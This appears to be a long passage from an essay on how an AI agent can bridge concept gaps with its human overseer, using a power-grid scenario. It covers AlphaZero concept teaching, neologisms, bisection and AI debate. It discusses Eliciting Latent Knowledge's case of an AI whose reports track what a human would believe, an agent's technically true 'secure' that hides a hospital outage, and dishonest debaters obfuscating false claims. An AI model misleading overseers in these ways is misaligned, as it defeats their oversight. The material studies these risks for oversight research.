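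In *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics*, Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish (2010) dispute the diagnosis. They point out that physicists also speak of heat flowing, and that both experts and beginners switch between pictures as the problem demands. If so, the manager can keep her picture of pipes and has only the much smaller task of learning where it stops working, so that she uses it for line limits and never for voltage.

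### What a semester of teaching achieves

The largest early body of evidence on changing such ideas comes from introductory physics. Richard Hake (1998), in *Interactive-Engagement Versus Traditional Methods*, collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students. Most had taken the Force Concept Inventory or an earlier version of it at the start and end of the course. This is a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers come from common-sense beliefs, for example that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. Hake measured each course by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

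$$g = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{initial score}}{100 - \text{initial score}}.$$

A class that rises from 40% to 55% has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so $g = 0.25$.

| Type of course | Courses | Students | Average $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, mainly lectures | 14 | 2,084 | 0.23 |
| Interactive, with tasks and immediate feedback | 48 | 4,458 | 0.48 |

Hake did not assign students to courses at random, and instructors volunteered their data, so poor results may be missing. Even so, none of the 14 traditional courses reached a normalized gain of 0.3. On average, a semester of being told the correct theory closed less than a quarter of the gap, while interactive teaching closed about half. An agent that only explains things to its overseer, however clearly, is using the weaker method.

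### A word before its meaning

How people acquire new concepts is an old puzzle. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people learn a word by testing guesses about its meaning, and that they must be able to think a guess before testing it. On this view, nobody can learn a concept they could not already express.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, replies in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) with the example of how children learn to count. Toddlers recite "one, two, three, four" long before they understand the words as numbers. At about two and a half, a child asked for one toy hands over one, but grabs a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later the child gets "two" right, and later "three". Then, usually after a year or more, the child can suddenly hand over the right number of toys for any number they can count to.

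In Carey's account, the words in the recited list are at first placeholders, and the child knows only their order. The child can also keep track of three or four objects at once and roughly compare large collections, but neither ability is enough to represent exactly seven. Eventually the child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and this gives every word in the list a meaning.

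Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the child's evidence fits other systems just as well, such as one in which the numbers start again after ten. The child must already have some way to rule those out, and so may start with more than Carey assumes.

If she is broadly right, there is an exception to Yudkowsky's advice that explainers support every new statement with something the audience already accepts. Learners who are building a concept have to work with terms for a while before they can interpret them, so an agent that waits until each word makes sense to them will never teach them the concept.

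### An air conditioner in the tenth century

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses an air conditioner as an example of a gap in concepts. People in the thirteenth century who saw the correct design in advance would still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that they don't know.

*Strong uncontainability*, an entry on LessWrong, uses the example of someone from the tenth century trying to cool a hot house. They understand the problem and can suggest good solutions, such as moving somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room. But if they happened to imagine an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything until they learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. The entry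 calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it has strategies that the observer would expect to fail even after hearing exactly what they are.

Suppose, going beyond the example, that the instructions were complete enough for tenth-century builders to make every part, including the power supply. They could follow each step and feel the cold air at the end, but they would probably conclude that the machine makes cold, since scholars of the period who followed Aristotle treated hot and cold as a pair of basic qualities. With that theory they would correctly predict that the machine cools an ordinary house, but they would also expect it to cool a sealed room with the whole machine inside. That room would get warmer, because an air conditioner only moves heat from one place to another and its motor adds more.

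So the builders don't know that compressing a gas warms it, which a teacher could demonstrate in minutes. They also lack the concept of cooling as the removal of heat, and to learn it they would have to put cooling in a different category. They could use the machine for years without needing either, until someone ran it in a closed room and the room got warmer.

The builders also have an advantage over the duty manager, because they can test the machine by switching it on, while her only way to test the power cut is to carry it out.

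How much an observer misses depends on the subject. Nobody can surprise a competent player at noughts and crosses. *Strong uncontainability* also notes that we know chemistry well enough to be sure that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The paper predicts surprises in rich and poorly understood subjects, with human psychology as its main example.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

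Chess offers a rare chance to test whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to four of the world's best players.

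They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed on to help someone solve a task. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while evaluating a position.

1. They took two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept positions from its games where the two preferred different moves. Whatever separates them is something that AlphaZero learned late.
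2. For each position AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers recorded the activations along each line, $z_t^+$ for the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for a worse one, at each move $t$.
3. They looked for the simplest vector $v$ that scores the preferred line at least as high as the worse one at every move:
$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t.$$
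The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.
4. They collected other positions in which the same vector separates good lines from bad. These prototypes serve as puzzles.

Most of the vectors were useless or familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier training snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of a concept's puzzles, trained it on some of the puzzles, and tested it on others. They then compared it with a snapshot trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

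To test for novelty, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857. A concept passed if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games, no matter how many were used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

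Each grandmaster first solved puzzles from three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
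| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But if each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still decent evidence of improvement in so small a group.

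Whether the players learned these particular concepts is less clear. The grandmasters had no comparison group, whereas the snapshots were compared with a group trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players this strong do so anyway.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where an enemy pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king enough to justify giving up the queen a few moves later for two lesser pieces. Strong players know all of these ideas, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way that went against the usual priorities of material and king safety. The players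 therefore mostly had to change their sense of when familiar ideas apply, as Gupta and his co-authors would have students do with pictures of heat.

The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and they caution that their descriptions may not capture it. The grandmasters still gained some skill, though no one could state the principle. An overseer might similarly learn from examples to recognise the agent's good decisions but be unable to explain why they are good.

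The design also cannot show that people can learn whatever a machine knows. The grandmasters never saw concepts that a slightly weaker AlphaZero could not pick up quickly, and the 97.6% filtered out this way may include some real concepts among the many useless ones. Schut and colleagues also chose players who were among the strongest alive, because they expected the concepts to lie just within such players' reach.

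### New words for what machines know

The grandmasters managed without words because chess teachers already teach with puzzles. For other fields, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines need to coin words for each other's concepts. They say a familiar word misleads because it leads people to assume that the machine means what they mean. When researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, a new name would have reminded them that the model's concept probably differed from human sentiment in ways they had not yet discovered. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a long description could replace any new word, but the same is true of an ordinary word like "house". They also grant that people can have a name for a concept without understanding it, so a new word starts out as what Carey calls a placeholder.

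Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. In one test, they tried to capture what Google's Gemma model counts as a good answer by having it rate its own answers and training the word on the best and worst. Asked for extremely good answers in this new sense, Gemma produced effusive ones that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. Asked for the opposite, it tended to refuse, and its average rating was 3.2. A person can learn from this that Gemma marks refusals down.

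Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained words for seven simple properties, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and asked the model what each word meant. To check a reply, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. A score of 100% means the answers changed as much as the training examples did.

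| What the prompt contained | Average over seven properties | The word for "uses *like* a lot" |
|---|---|---|
| The new word | 92% | 103% |
| The model's own long description of it | 83% | 32% |
| The model's first one-word synonym | 25% | 2% |

The long descriptions did well on average, but in the last column the model's description of its own word left out most of the word's effect. The model also gave some odd synonyms, such as "lack" for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When Hewitt et al. asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also shortened its answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt et al. call such words machine-only synonyms. Two agents could agree on what "lack" means while a person reading their messages misunderstood it.

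These experiments measure how the words affect models. The harder part of the proposal is that a person could learn a machine's concept by learning the word for it. The closest evidence for that still comes from four grandmasters, who learned a machine's concepts without words.

### True in the agent's terms

The agent may also use the overseer's words with a different meaning, and then neither side will notice that a concept is missing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI's internal state might register the trick, while a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

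They would like to train a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about the vault, but they can train it only on questions whose answers they know. Two different reporters would do equally well on those questions. One translates the AI's internal state into human terms, and the other works out what a person looking at the evidence would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, which is when an overseer needs the report.

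The translating reporter is also harder to build when the AI's categories are further from the person's. If nothing inside the AI corresponds neatly to "the diamond is in the vault", somebody has to decide which pattern of activity should count as that fact. The problem of matching the two sets of categories is called ontology identification. Christiano and his co-authors considered remedies such as penalties for complicated or slow reporters, and found a possible counterexample to each.

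An agent can do this without meaning to deceive. Suppose the grid agent has learned a category that its designers labelled "secure", meaning that voltages across the connected network will hold for the next hour. It tells the manager that the grid will be secure after the cut. This is true, because a district without power is no longer part of the connected network. She takes "secure" to mean that customers will have electricity, so she doesn't think to ask about the hospital in the district. The inferential distance seems to be zero because every word is familiar to her.

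### Do capable learners end up with the same concepts?

All this would matter less if capable minds tended to form the same categories. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that they do, because a network that has to do many tasks well has fewer ways to succeed, and the surest way is to model the world that produced the data. Among the 78 vision models they compared, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar, even though the language models were given captions and the vision models were given pictures.

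AlphaZero offers similar evidence. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations, even though it was trained without any human games. This weighs against the claim in *AGI Ruin* that what goes on inside an AI is very likely "incredibly alien".

The agreement between language and vision models was modest, about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and his co-authors leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. Being able to read a concept from a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that any narrowing of the gap so far reflects machines catching up with people, and that superhuman machines will widen it again.

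Even if the hypothesis is right, it predicts that learners converge on an accurate model of the world, and an overseer may not have one. Two physicists who each work out relativity will agree with each other about mass and disagree with a Newtonian. But if the agent's categories track real features of the world, the overseer can in principle learn them by studying the world, as engineers learned about voltage collapse, rather than by deciphering the agent.

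### Is anything closed to us?

*Strong uncontainability* ends with the open question of whether a superintelligence could know something it could not explain to people even after they had seen it work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough memory and time. If human brains are universal in this sense, Deutsch reasons, other minds can be faster or hold more at once but cannot think kinds of thoughts that people cannot. Writing, computers and other aids can make up for differences in speed and memory.

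In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never reach it. Monkeys are closed to much that people understand, and he thinks people are closed to some properties too, since he sees no reason why evolution should have produced a mind with no limits. He suggests that one such property is whatever makes a brain conscious. We observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he argues that neither could lead us to a concept that connects the two.

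Daniel Dennett replied that monkeys are not puzzled by electrons, since they cannot even understand the question, whereas people often ask about consciousness. That weakens the comparison with monkeys, but people may be able to ask a question without being able to understand the answer. Deutsch's argument also has a gap. A person with enough paper could carry out by hand every operation of a mind that understands something, which *Strong uncontainability* sets aside as a trivial sense of explaining. The dispute is over whether the person would then understand it too. Working by hand at one operation a second, a person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations per second.

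Experiments are unlikely to settle soon whether some machine concepts are beyond human understanding. If people learn a concept from a machine, that shows only that they could learn that one, and a failure might only mean that nobody has found the right way to teach it.

### A decision due this week

A utility might give the manager a week to decide whether the agent may cut power on its own whenever a new danger measure it has devised passes a certain level. On Deutsch's view, she could eventually understand the measure. But new concepts can take a long time to learn. Children need a year or more to build the concept of number, and good physics teaching closed about half the gap in students' understanding in a semester. The manager will not understand the measure within the week, whether it would take her ten years or is permanently beyond her.

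How easily she can learn the concept depends on how close it is to what she already knows. The grandmasters improved after studying a dozen or so puzzles because the ideas were just beyond what they knew. If the measure is mostly a new combination of voltage, load and distance to the nearest plant, a week of worked cases may be enough for her to learn it. She can check whether she has learned it by trying a case where her old understanding gives a different answer from the agent's, such as the sealed room in the air conditioner example.

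If the concept is too far from what she already understands, she can do what the tenth-century builders would do and see whether the measure works. The agent can run it on ten years of the utility's records, and she can check in her own terms how often it warned before the lights went out and how often it raised a false alarm. She should state those terms herself, hospitals included, because "secure" may not mean what she thinks. The records cover only past situations, so they give her good reason to trust the measure on an ordinary winter evening but little reason to trust it on a night unlike any before. She could keep the decision herself on such nights.

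The dispute between Deutsch and McGinn matters more when a utility is deciding whether to spend ten years training its managers to follow the agent. If McGinn is right, some of that money could be wasted.

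## Finding the first step the overseer does not accept

Learning a new concept can take months, but in many disputes the overseer already accepts most of the agent's argument. Explaining the whole argument wastes her time on steps she would have accepted. It can be faster for the agent to find the point of first divergence, the earliest step she doesn't know or doesn't accept, and start explaining there.

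The standard search method is bisection.

1. The agent writes its argument as a numbered list of steps. The overseer accepts the starting point but not the conclusion.
2. The agent asks whether she accepts the step in the middle.
3. If she does, the agent keeps only the second half of the list. If she doesn't, it keeps only the first half.
4. It repeats this until a step she accepts comes directly before one she doesn't.

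Suppose there are 1,000 steps and the overseer accepts every step before step 300 but none from step 300 on. The agent asks about steps 500 (no), 250 (yes), 375 (no), 312 (no), 281 (yes), 296 (yes), 304 (no), 300 (no), 298 (yes) and 299 (yes). For $n$ steps the search takes at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ questions, which is 10 for a thousand steps and 20 for a million.

Explaining all 1,000 steps at 100 seconds each would take almost 28 hours. Finding the first step the overseer does not accept takes ten questions, or a little over three minutes at 20 seconds each. The agent still has to explain step 300 and anything she lacks after it, so the method saves the most time when she is missing very little.

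### How the search can go wrong

Bisection assumes that the steps form a single line, but most arguments branch. In a branching argument, the agent can start at the conclusion, ask the overseer about each claim that directly supports it, and repeat the process with one she rejects. If every claim rests on three others, an argument with 1,093 claims has six levels below the conclusion, and the search takes at most 18 questions. If she accepts all three supporting claims but not the claim itself, she is rejecting the inference between them.

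Bisection also assumes that if she accepts a step, she accepts every step before it. Suppose she rejects step 120 but accepts step 500 for other reasons. The agent then searches only the second half of the list and never finds the gap at step 120. This does no harm if her reasons are good, because she can reach step 500 without step 120. But the duty manager might accept that voltage sags as load rises because she imagines customers using the electricity up, and then misunderstand what the agent builds on it. If there are many gaps, each needs its own search. With 100 gaps in 1,000 steps, that could take 1,000 questions, so the agent might as well go through the list in order.

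Finally, her answers have to be reliable. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Asking three differently worded questions about each step and taking the majority answer raises this to 75%, but takes 30 questions. That works only if the errors are independent. A manager who thinks "secure" means that customers will have electricity will probably make the same mistake in all three answers.

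### Two computers and a weak referee

Computer scientists use bisection to settle disputes about calculations that are too long to repeat. Two parties run the same program and report different results, and a referee with little computing power has to decide between them. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak referee with several provers, one of them honest, to Feige and colleagues. Later protocols of this kind were simpler and much more efficient than those with a single untrusted prover.

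*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a typical procedure. At any step, each party can compute a hash of the machine's state, which is a short fingerprint that almost certainly differs if anything in the machine's memory differs. The parties agree on the first hash but not the last. The referee guides them through a binary search to a single step where they agree on the hash before it but not the one after. One party then supplies the data that the step reads and writes, and the referee runs that step itself.

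For a calculation of a trillion steps, the search takes 40 rounds. The referee's effort grows as $O(k \log t + k \log s)$, where $t$ is the number of steps, $s$ is the size of the memory, and $k$ depends on the length of a hash. The parties do most of the computation, because they have to run the program and recompute hashes of its whole memory.

*Outsourcing Computation* (2019) arranges the hashes in a tree, each computed from the two below it. Two parties who disagree about a hash must disagree about at least one of the two below it, so the referee can follow the disagreement down to the first block of data where they differ. If one party's hash doesn't match the two below it, the referee identifies that party as a liar without searching further.

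A search can also use fewer rounds by splitting the list into more parts. In *BitVMX* (2024), a system for settling such disputes on Bitcoin, $l$ rounds of splitting the list $n$ ways cover $n^l$ steps, but a larger $n$ requires the prover to publish more data in each round. An agent could show its overseer nine intermediate claims at a time and ask for the first one she doubts. Three rounds would cover 1,000 steps, although she would read 27 claims instead of the 10 that binary search requires. This would help if waiting for her replies took much longer than her reading.

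The referee can settle the dispute because it can carry out any single step, and because both parties have run the whole calculation. The duty manager has not worked through the agent's argument, and nobody else in the control room can act as referee.

### Debate between AI systems

Debate adds an opponent that can follow the whole argument. In the protocol that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed, two AI systems defend different answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most truthful and useful information. When a claim rests on several smaller ones, the opponent attacks the one it considers weakest. The defender then breaks that claim down, and this repeats until what remains is small enough for the judge to assess. If each claim rests on three others, through six levels, the judge would examine only one of the 729 claims at the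 bottom. With perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs can handle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) discuss how debate saves the judge's time in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had run trial debates between people, described a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that neither debater knows which one is false.

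For example, suppose a number is the product of two large primes and a debater claims it is prime. The debater splits the claim into two: that the number has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range, and none in the upper half. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing a divisor, so it knows that one half of the claim is false but not which. Narrowing a million possible divisors down to one takes about 20 halvings, so an opponent that guesses each time will reach the false claim in about one in a million debates. A computer could try all million divisors, but it couldn't try every possible divisor of a number hundreds of digits long.

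In this example, the opponent could instead show the judge the result of the quick test. It couldn't do this if it doubted the claim for a reason the judge can't check, such as a pattern it learned from thousands of similar cases.

An argument can also be weak even if no step looks wrong. If 1,000 independent steps are each 99.9% certain, the chance that they all hold is about 37%, yet an opponent who had to name the faulty step would be unable to identify one.

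*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability and doesn't have to say which part is false. The prover must then choose one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no divisor. If the prover hasn't found the divisor either, it cannot show that these estimates are wrong.

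"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computation, even if the argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can always win if it breaks its claim into solvable parts and the breakdown is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument above is unstable, because lowering the probability of every step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The average of 1,000 readings is stable, because changing each reading by 0.1% moves the average by at most 0.1%.

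The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety. On the grid, though, rejecting a true warning leaves the district connected, and the region loses power. The researchers expect training to steer provers towards stable arguments, but the guarantee for honest provers assumes a stable argument exists.

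### Placement tests that allow for mistakes

In a bisection, one wrong answer can permanently send the search to the wrong half. Adaptive placement tests avoid this by keeping every possible knowledge state under consideration and adjusting its probability after each answer. *Learning Sequences* describes how ALEKS did this in 2006. The test started with equal probabilities for all states and updated them by Bayes' rule. The probability that a student knew a concept was the sum of the probabilities of all the states that contained it. The test then asked about the concept whose probability was closest to 50%.

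Suppose an agent uses this method to find out which of items 5 to 7 the manager knows. Each item depends on the one before, so there are four possible states. She has a 10% chance of answering wrongly about an item she knows and an 80% chance about one she doesn't. Before the test, the probabilities that she knows items 5, 6 and 7 are 75%, 50% and 25%, so the agent asks about item 6. She gets it wrong.

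| Items she has | Before | Chance of a wrong answer | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 25% | 80% | 44% |
| 5 | 25% | 80% | 44% |
| 5 and 6 | 25% | 10% | 6% |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 25% | 10% | 6% |

The probability that she knows item 5 is now 56%, and the probabilities for the other two are 11% and 6%, so the agent asks about item 5 next. If she gets that wrong too, there is an 86% chance that she has none of the three. If she had guessed item 6 correctly, the two states without it would still have had a combined probability of 18%, so the agent could have used her later answers to correct the mistake.

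Such a test cannot identify a person's state with certainty when there are many possible states. Thirty right-or-wrong answers can distinguish at most about a billion cases, far fewer than the $10^{23}$ possible states in the ALEKS placement course. The test instead gives a state that fits the answers well.

Reducing the test result to a single score can discard information the agent needs. *Detecting Concepts Crucial for Success in Mathematics Courses* (2013) lists American universities that were placing students with these tests, including Purdue and the University of Illinois. All of them reduced each student's state to the percentage of items mastered, the kind of score that Doignon and Falmagne had wanted to replace. An agent that knew only that the manager had mastered 40% of the items wouldn't know where to start.

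These tests measure what a person knows, which may differ from what she accepts. A grid engineer could answer every question about voltage collapse correctly and still think the agent is wrong about the neighbouring utility.

### A dispute that everyone can locate

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with $a + b = c$ and no common factor. It limits how often $c$ can be much larger than the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. In $1 + 8 = 9$, that product is $2 \times 3 = 6$, so $c$ is larger. Under the conjecture, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have $c$ larger than the product raised to that power.

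Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012. The proof relies on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he set out in four long papers. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix concluded that the argument fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Scholze objected that it is unclear there which of two quantities an object stands for.

Finding the disputed step did not end the dispute. Scholze later told *Nature* that his judgment had not changed, according to *Latest on abc*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog. *Eine neue Geometrie*, published by Spektrum, reports that most specialists consider the conjecture open and the theory flawed.

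In March 2026, after meeting for more than a year, a group of mathematicians announced Project LANA, which aims to check the theory in Lean. One of them, Yuichiro Hoshi, works at Mochizuki's institute and had taken on explaining the theory to the others. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), he admits that many members still feel there is "some insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. Adam Topaz, another member, says they can now state the difficulty precisely enough to write it in Lean, but cannot get past it.

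The group's interim report in July identified the same point in the proof. According to ZEN University's summary in *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the original papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the same kind of quantity are "tautologically equivalent". The group did not decide whether the proof has a gap or its members don't yet understand it well enough. But Woit, a critic of the proof, concluded in *Various and Sundry* that the group had found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had said there was a problem.

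Mochizuki is also writing Lean code. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he calls the logic of the disputed part simple and sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. He adds an intermediate result between the theorem and the corollary, called 3.11.5, that is not in the original papers. This continues the search for the first unaccepted step inside the disputed part. By April 2026 he had skeletal code for the part from 3.11.5 to the corollary, but it was not ready for release.

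He also describes a vicious cycle that explainers of other subjects may recognise. Mathematicians won't study the papers seriously until they are confident the theory is correct, but he says they can't understand its logic without studying the papers in detail. A short summary doesn't help, because people refuse to believe that such a simple argument could prove so much.

The first step a reader does not accept depends on the reader. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, thinks the theory can be repaired and finds its main weakness in a theorem from an earlier paper on which Mochizuki built.

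In refereed computation, the referee settles the dispute by carrying out the last step. Here the two sides disagree about whether two things are the same, and no one has the authority to decide. Lean could act as referee if both sides accepted the same formal definitions and statements, but as Topaz points out, only mathematicians can judge whether those are right. An overseer who rejects a step faces the same uncertainty as the LANA group, because the search alone cannot show whether the agent made a mistake or she is missing a concept.

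### Letting the overseer ask

So far the agent or a referee has chosen the questions. An overseer may want to choose some herself, as Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. They first gave eight people a spreadsheet agent that paused after each step, described what it had done, and highlighted the cells it had changed. The participants said this made the work easier to check, but three of them wanted to ask follow-up questions. One complained that the agent didn't explain why it had chosen one option over the others.

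All eight were also unsure what to examine. Very small steps interrupted their work, and large ones were hard to check. The researchers therefore built a new version, PISTA, which stops only when it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps. Users can question it about a step, correct only that step, and compare the results of different corrections.

Sixteen people then used both PISTA and a version that only did the task and summarised it. With PISTA, their explanations of what the agent had done included an average of 4.38 relevant points instead of 2.94. They found 2.12 problems per session instead of 1.75, and completed 53% of the subtasks instead of 50%. The last two differences are too small for a study of this size to show that checking improved. One participant said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", so a clear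 view of each step may also make people check less.

Checking steps in order is slower than bisection, but it lets the overseer stop a mistake before the agent builds on it. Bisection suits an argument that is already complete.

### A manager and an engineer in the control room

On the grid, the agent can assume that anyone on duty accepts items 1 to 4, so it searches items 5 to 10. Suppose each question takes 20 seconds.

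An engineer accepts items 7 and 8 but doubts item 9, that the utility cannot count on its neighbour. The agent finds this out with three questions in one minute. It doesn't have to explain reactive power, and nine minutes remain to phone the neighbouring control room.

The duty manager doesn't understand item 7 or item 5. After two questions, the agent knows that the explanation has to start at item 5, where it would have started without the search. The search took 40 of her 600 seconds, and explaining the six items she still needs takes 600, so the explanation overruns the deadline by 40 seconds. The search also never reached item 9, the one missing item that she may know more about than the agent.

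Working down from the conclusion suits her better. The agent asks about items 8 and 9, the two claims that directly support the cut. She can't judge whether tonight's readings are near the point of collapse, but she can say whether the neighbour can send power. If it can, the agent has to reconsider after 40 seconds, without having taught her anything. If she confirms that it can't, the agent needs 500 seconds to explain the five remaining items, which leaves her one minute to decide.

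## People and shared languages that bridge expertise gaps

On the grid, the agent needed one minute to find an engineer's doubt, but explaining the case to the duty manager takes most of the ten minutes. A utility could therefore put someone between the agent and the manager who speaks the agent's language, even if that person can't do its calculations. Sociologists have studied how far people can get in a field by learning to talk about it, and historians have studied groups that worked together without learning each other's theories.

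### Talking physics without doing it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2015) distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Expertise Revisited I*. Contributory experts can do the work of a field, such as building an instrument. Interactional experts speak the field's language well enough to make sound technical judgements, though they can't do the work themselves. Collins and Evans think that managers of technical projects rely on interactional expertise, and that peer review would be impossible without it.

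The idea of interactional expertise grew out of an argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins concluded that a community needs its practices to develop a language, but that one person can learn it from talk alone. In the strongest version of this claim, no language-only test could distinguish a fully immersed interactional expert from someone who does the work. Collins and Evans call it a bold conjecture that may be wrong. In 2007 they tried to find its limit by testing people who had been blind from a very early age, and were surprised not to find one.

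Collins's own example comes from gravitational-wave physics, the search for tiny ripples in space. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to about the required level, so the extra length would do the rest. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which strengthens the laser light inside the instrument. It had not, and the large detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether the new configuration could introduce new noise. "Of course," said Barish, though he regarded such noise as a matter of hard work rather than fundamental physics.

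The premise gap Collins found was Barish's unstated assumption that the prototype and the full-size detector would behave alike. Collins found it with help from the doubts of Bob Spero, a disaffected scientist on the project. An overseer who hears only from the agent has no insider like Spero to raise such doubts.

Collins also invited readers of the transcript to guess his question before reading on. He wrote that anyone who couldn't had less expertise than he did, however clear Barish's argument had seemed to them. An overseer can use the same check by trying to guess what an informed critic would ask next.

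### Passing as a physicist

To test his fluency, Collins took part in an imitation game modelled on Alan Turing's test for machines. A physicist asked him and a gravitational-wave physicist the same seven technical questions. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

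According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), Collins believed this proved that outsiders such as peer reviewers and science journalists can acquire interactional expertise. The evidence is weaker than that, because the rules excluded mathematics and personal questions, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. Seven judges may also have been undecided only because seven short answers reveal little.

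*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a more informative test. Four groups answered eight new questions, such as whether a single detector could locate the source of a continuous wave. Markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
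|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
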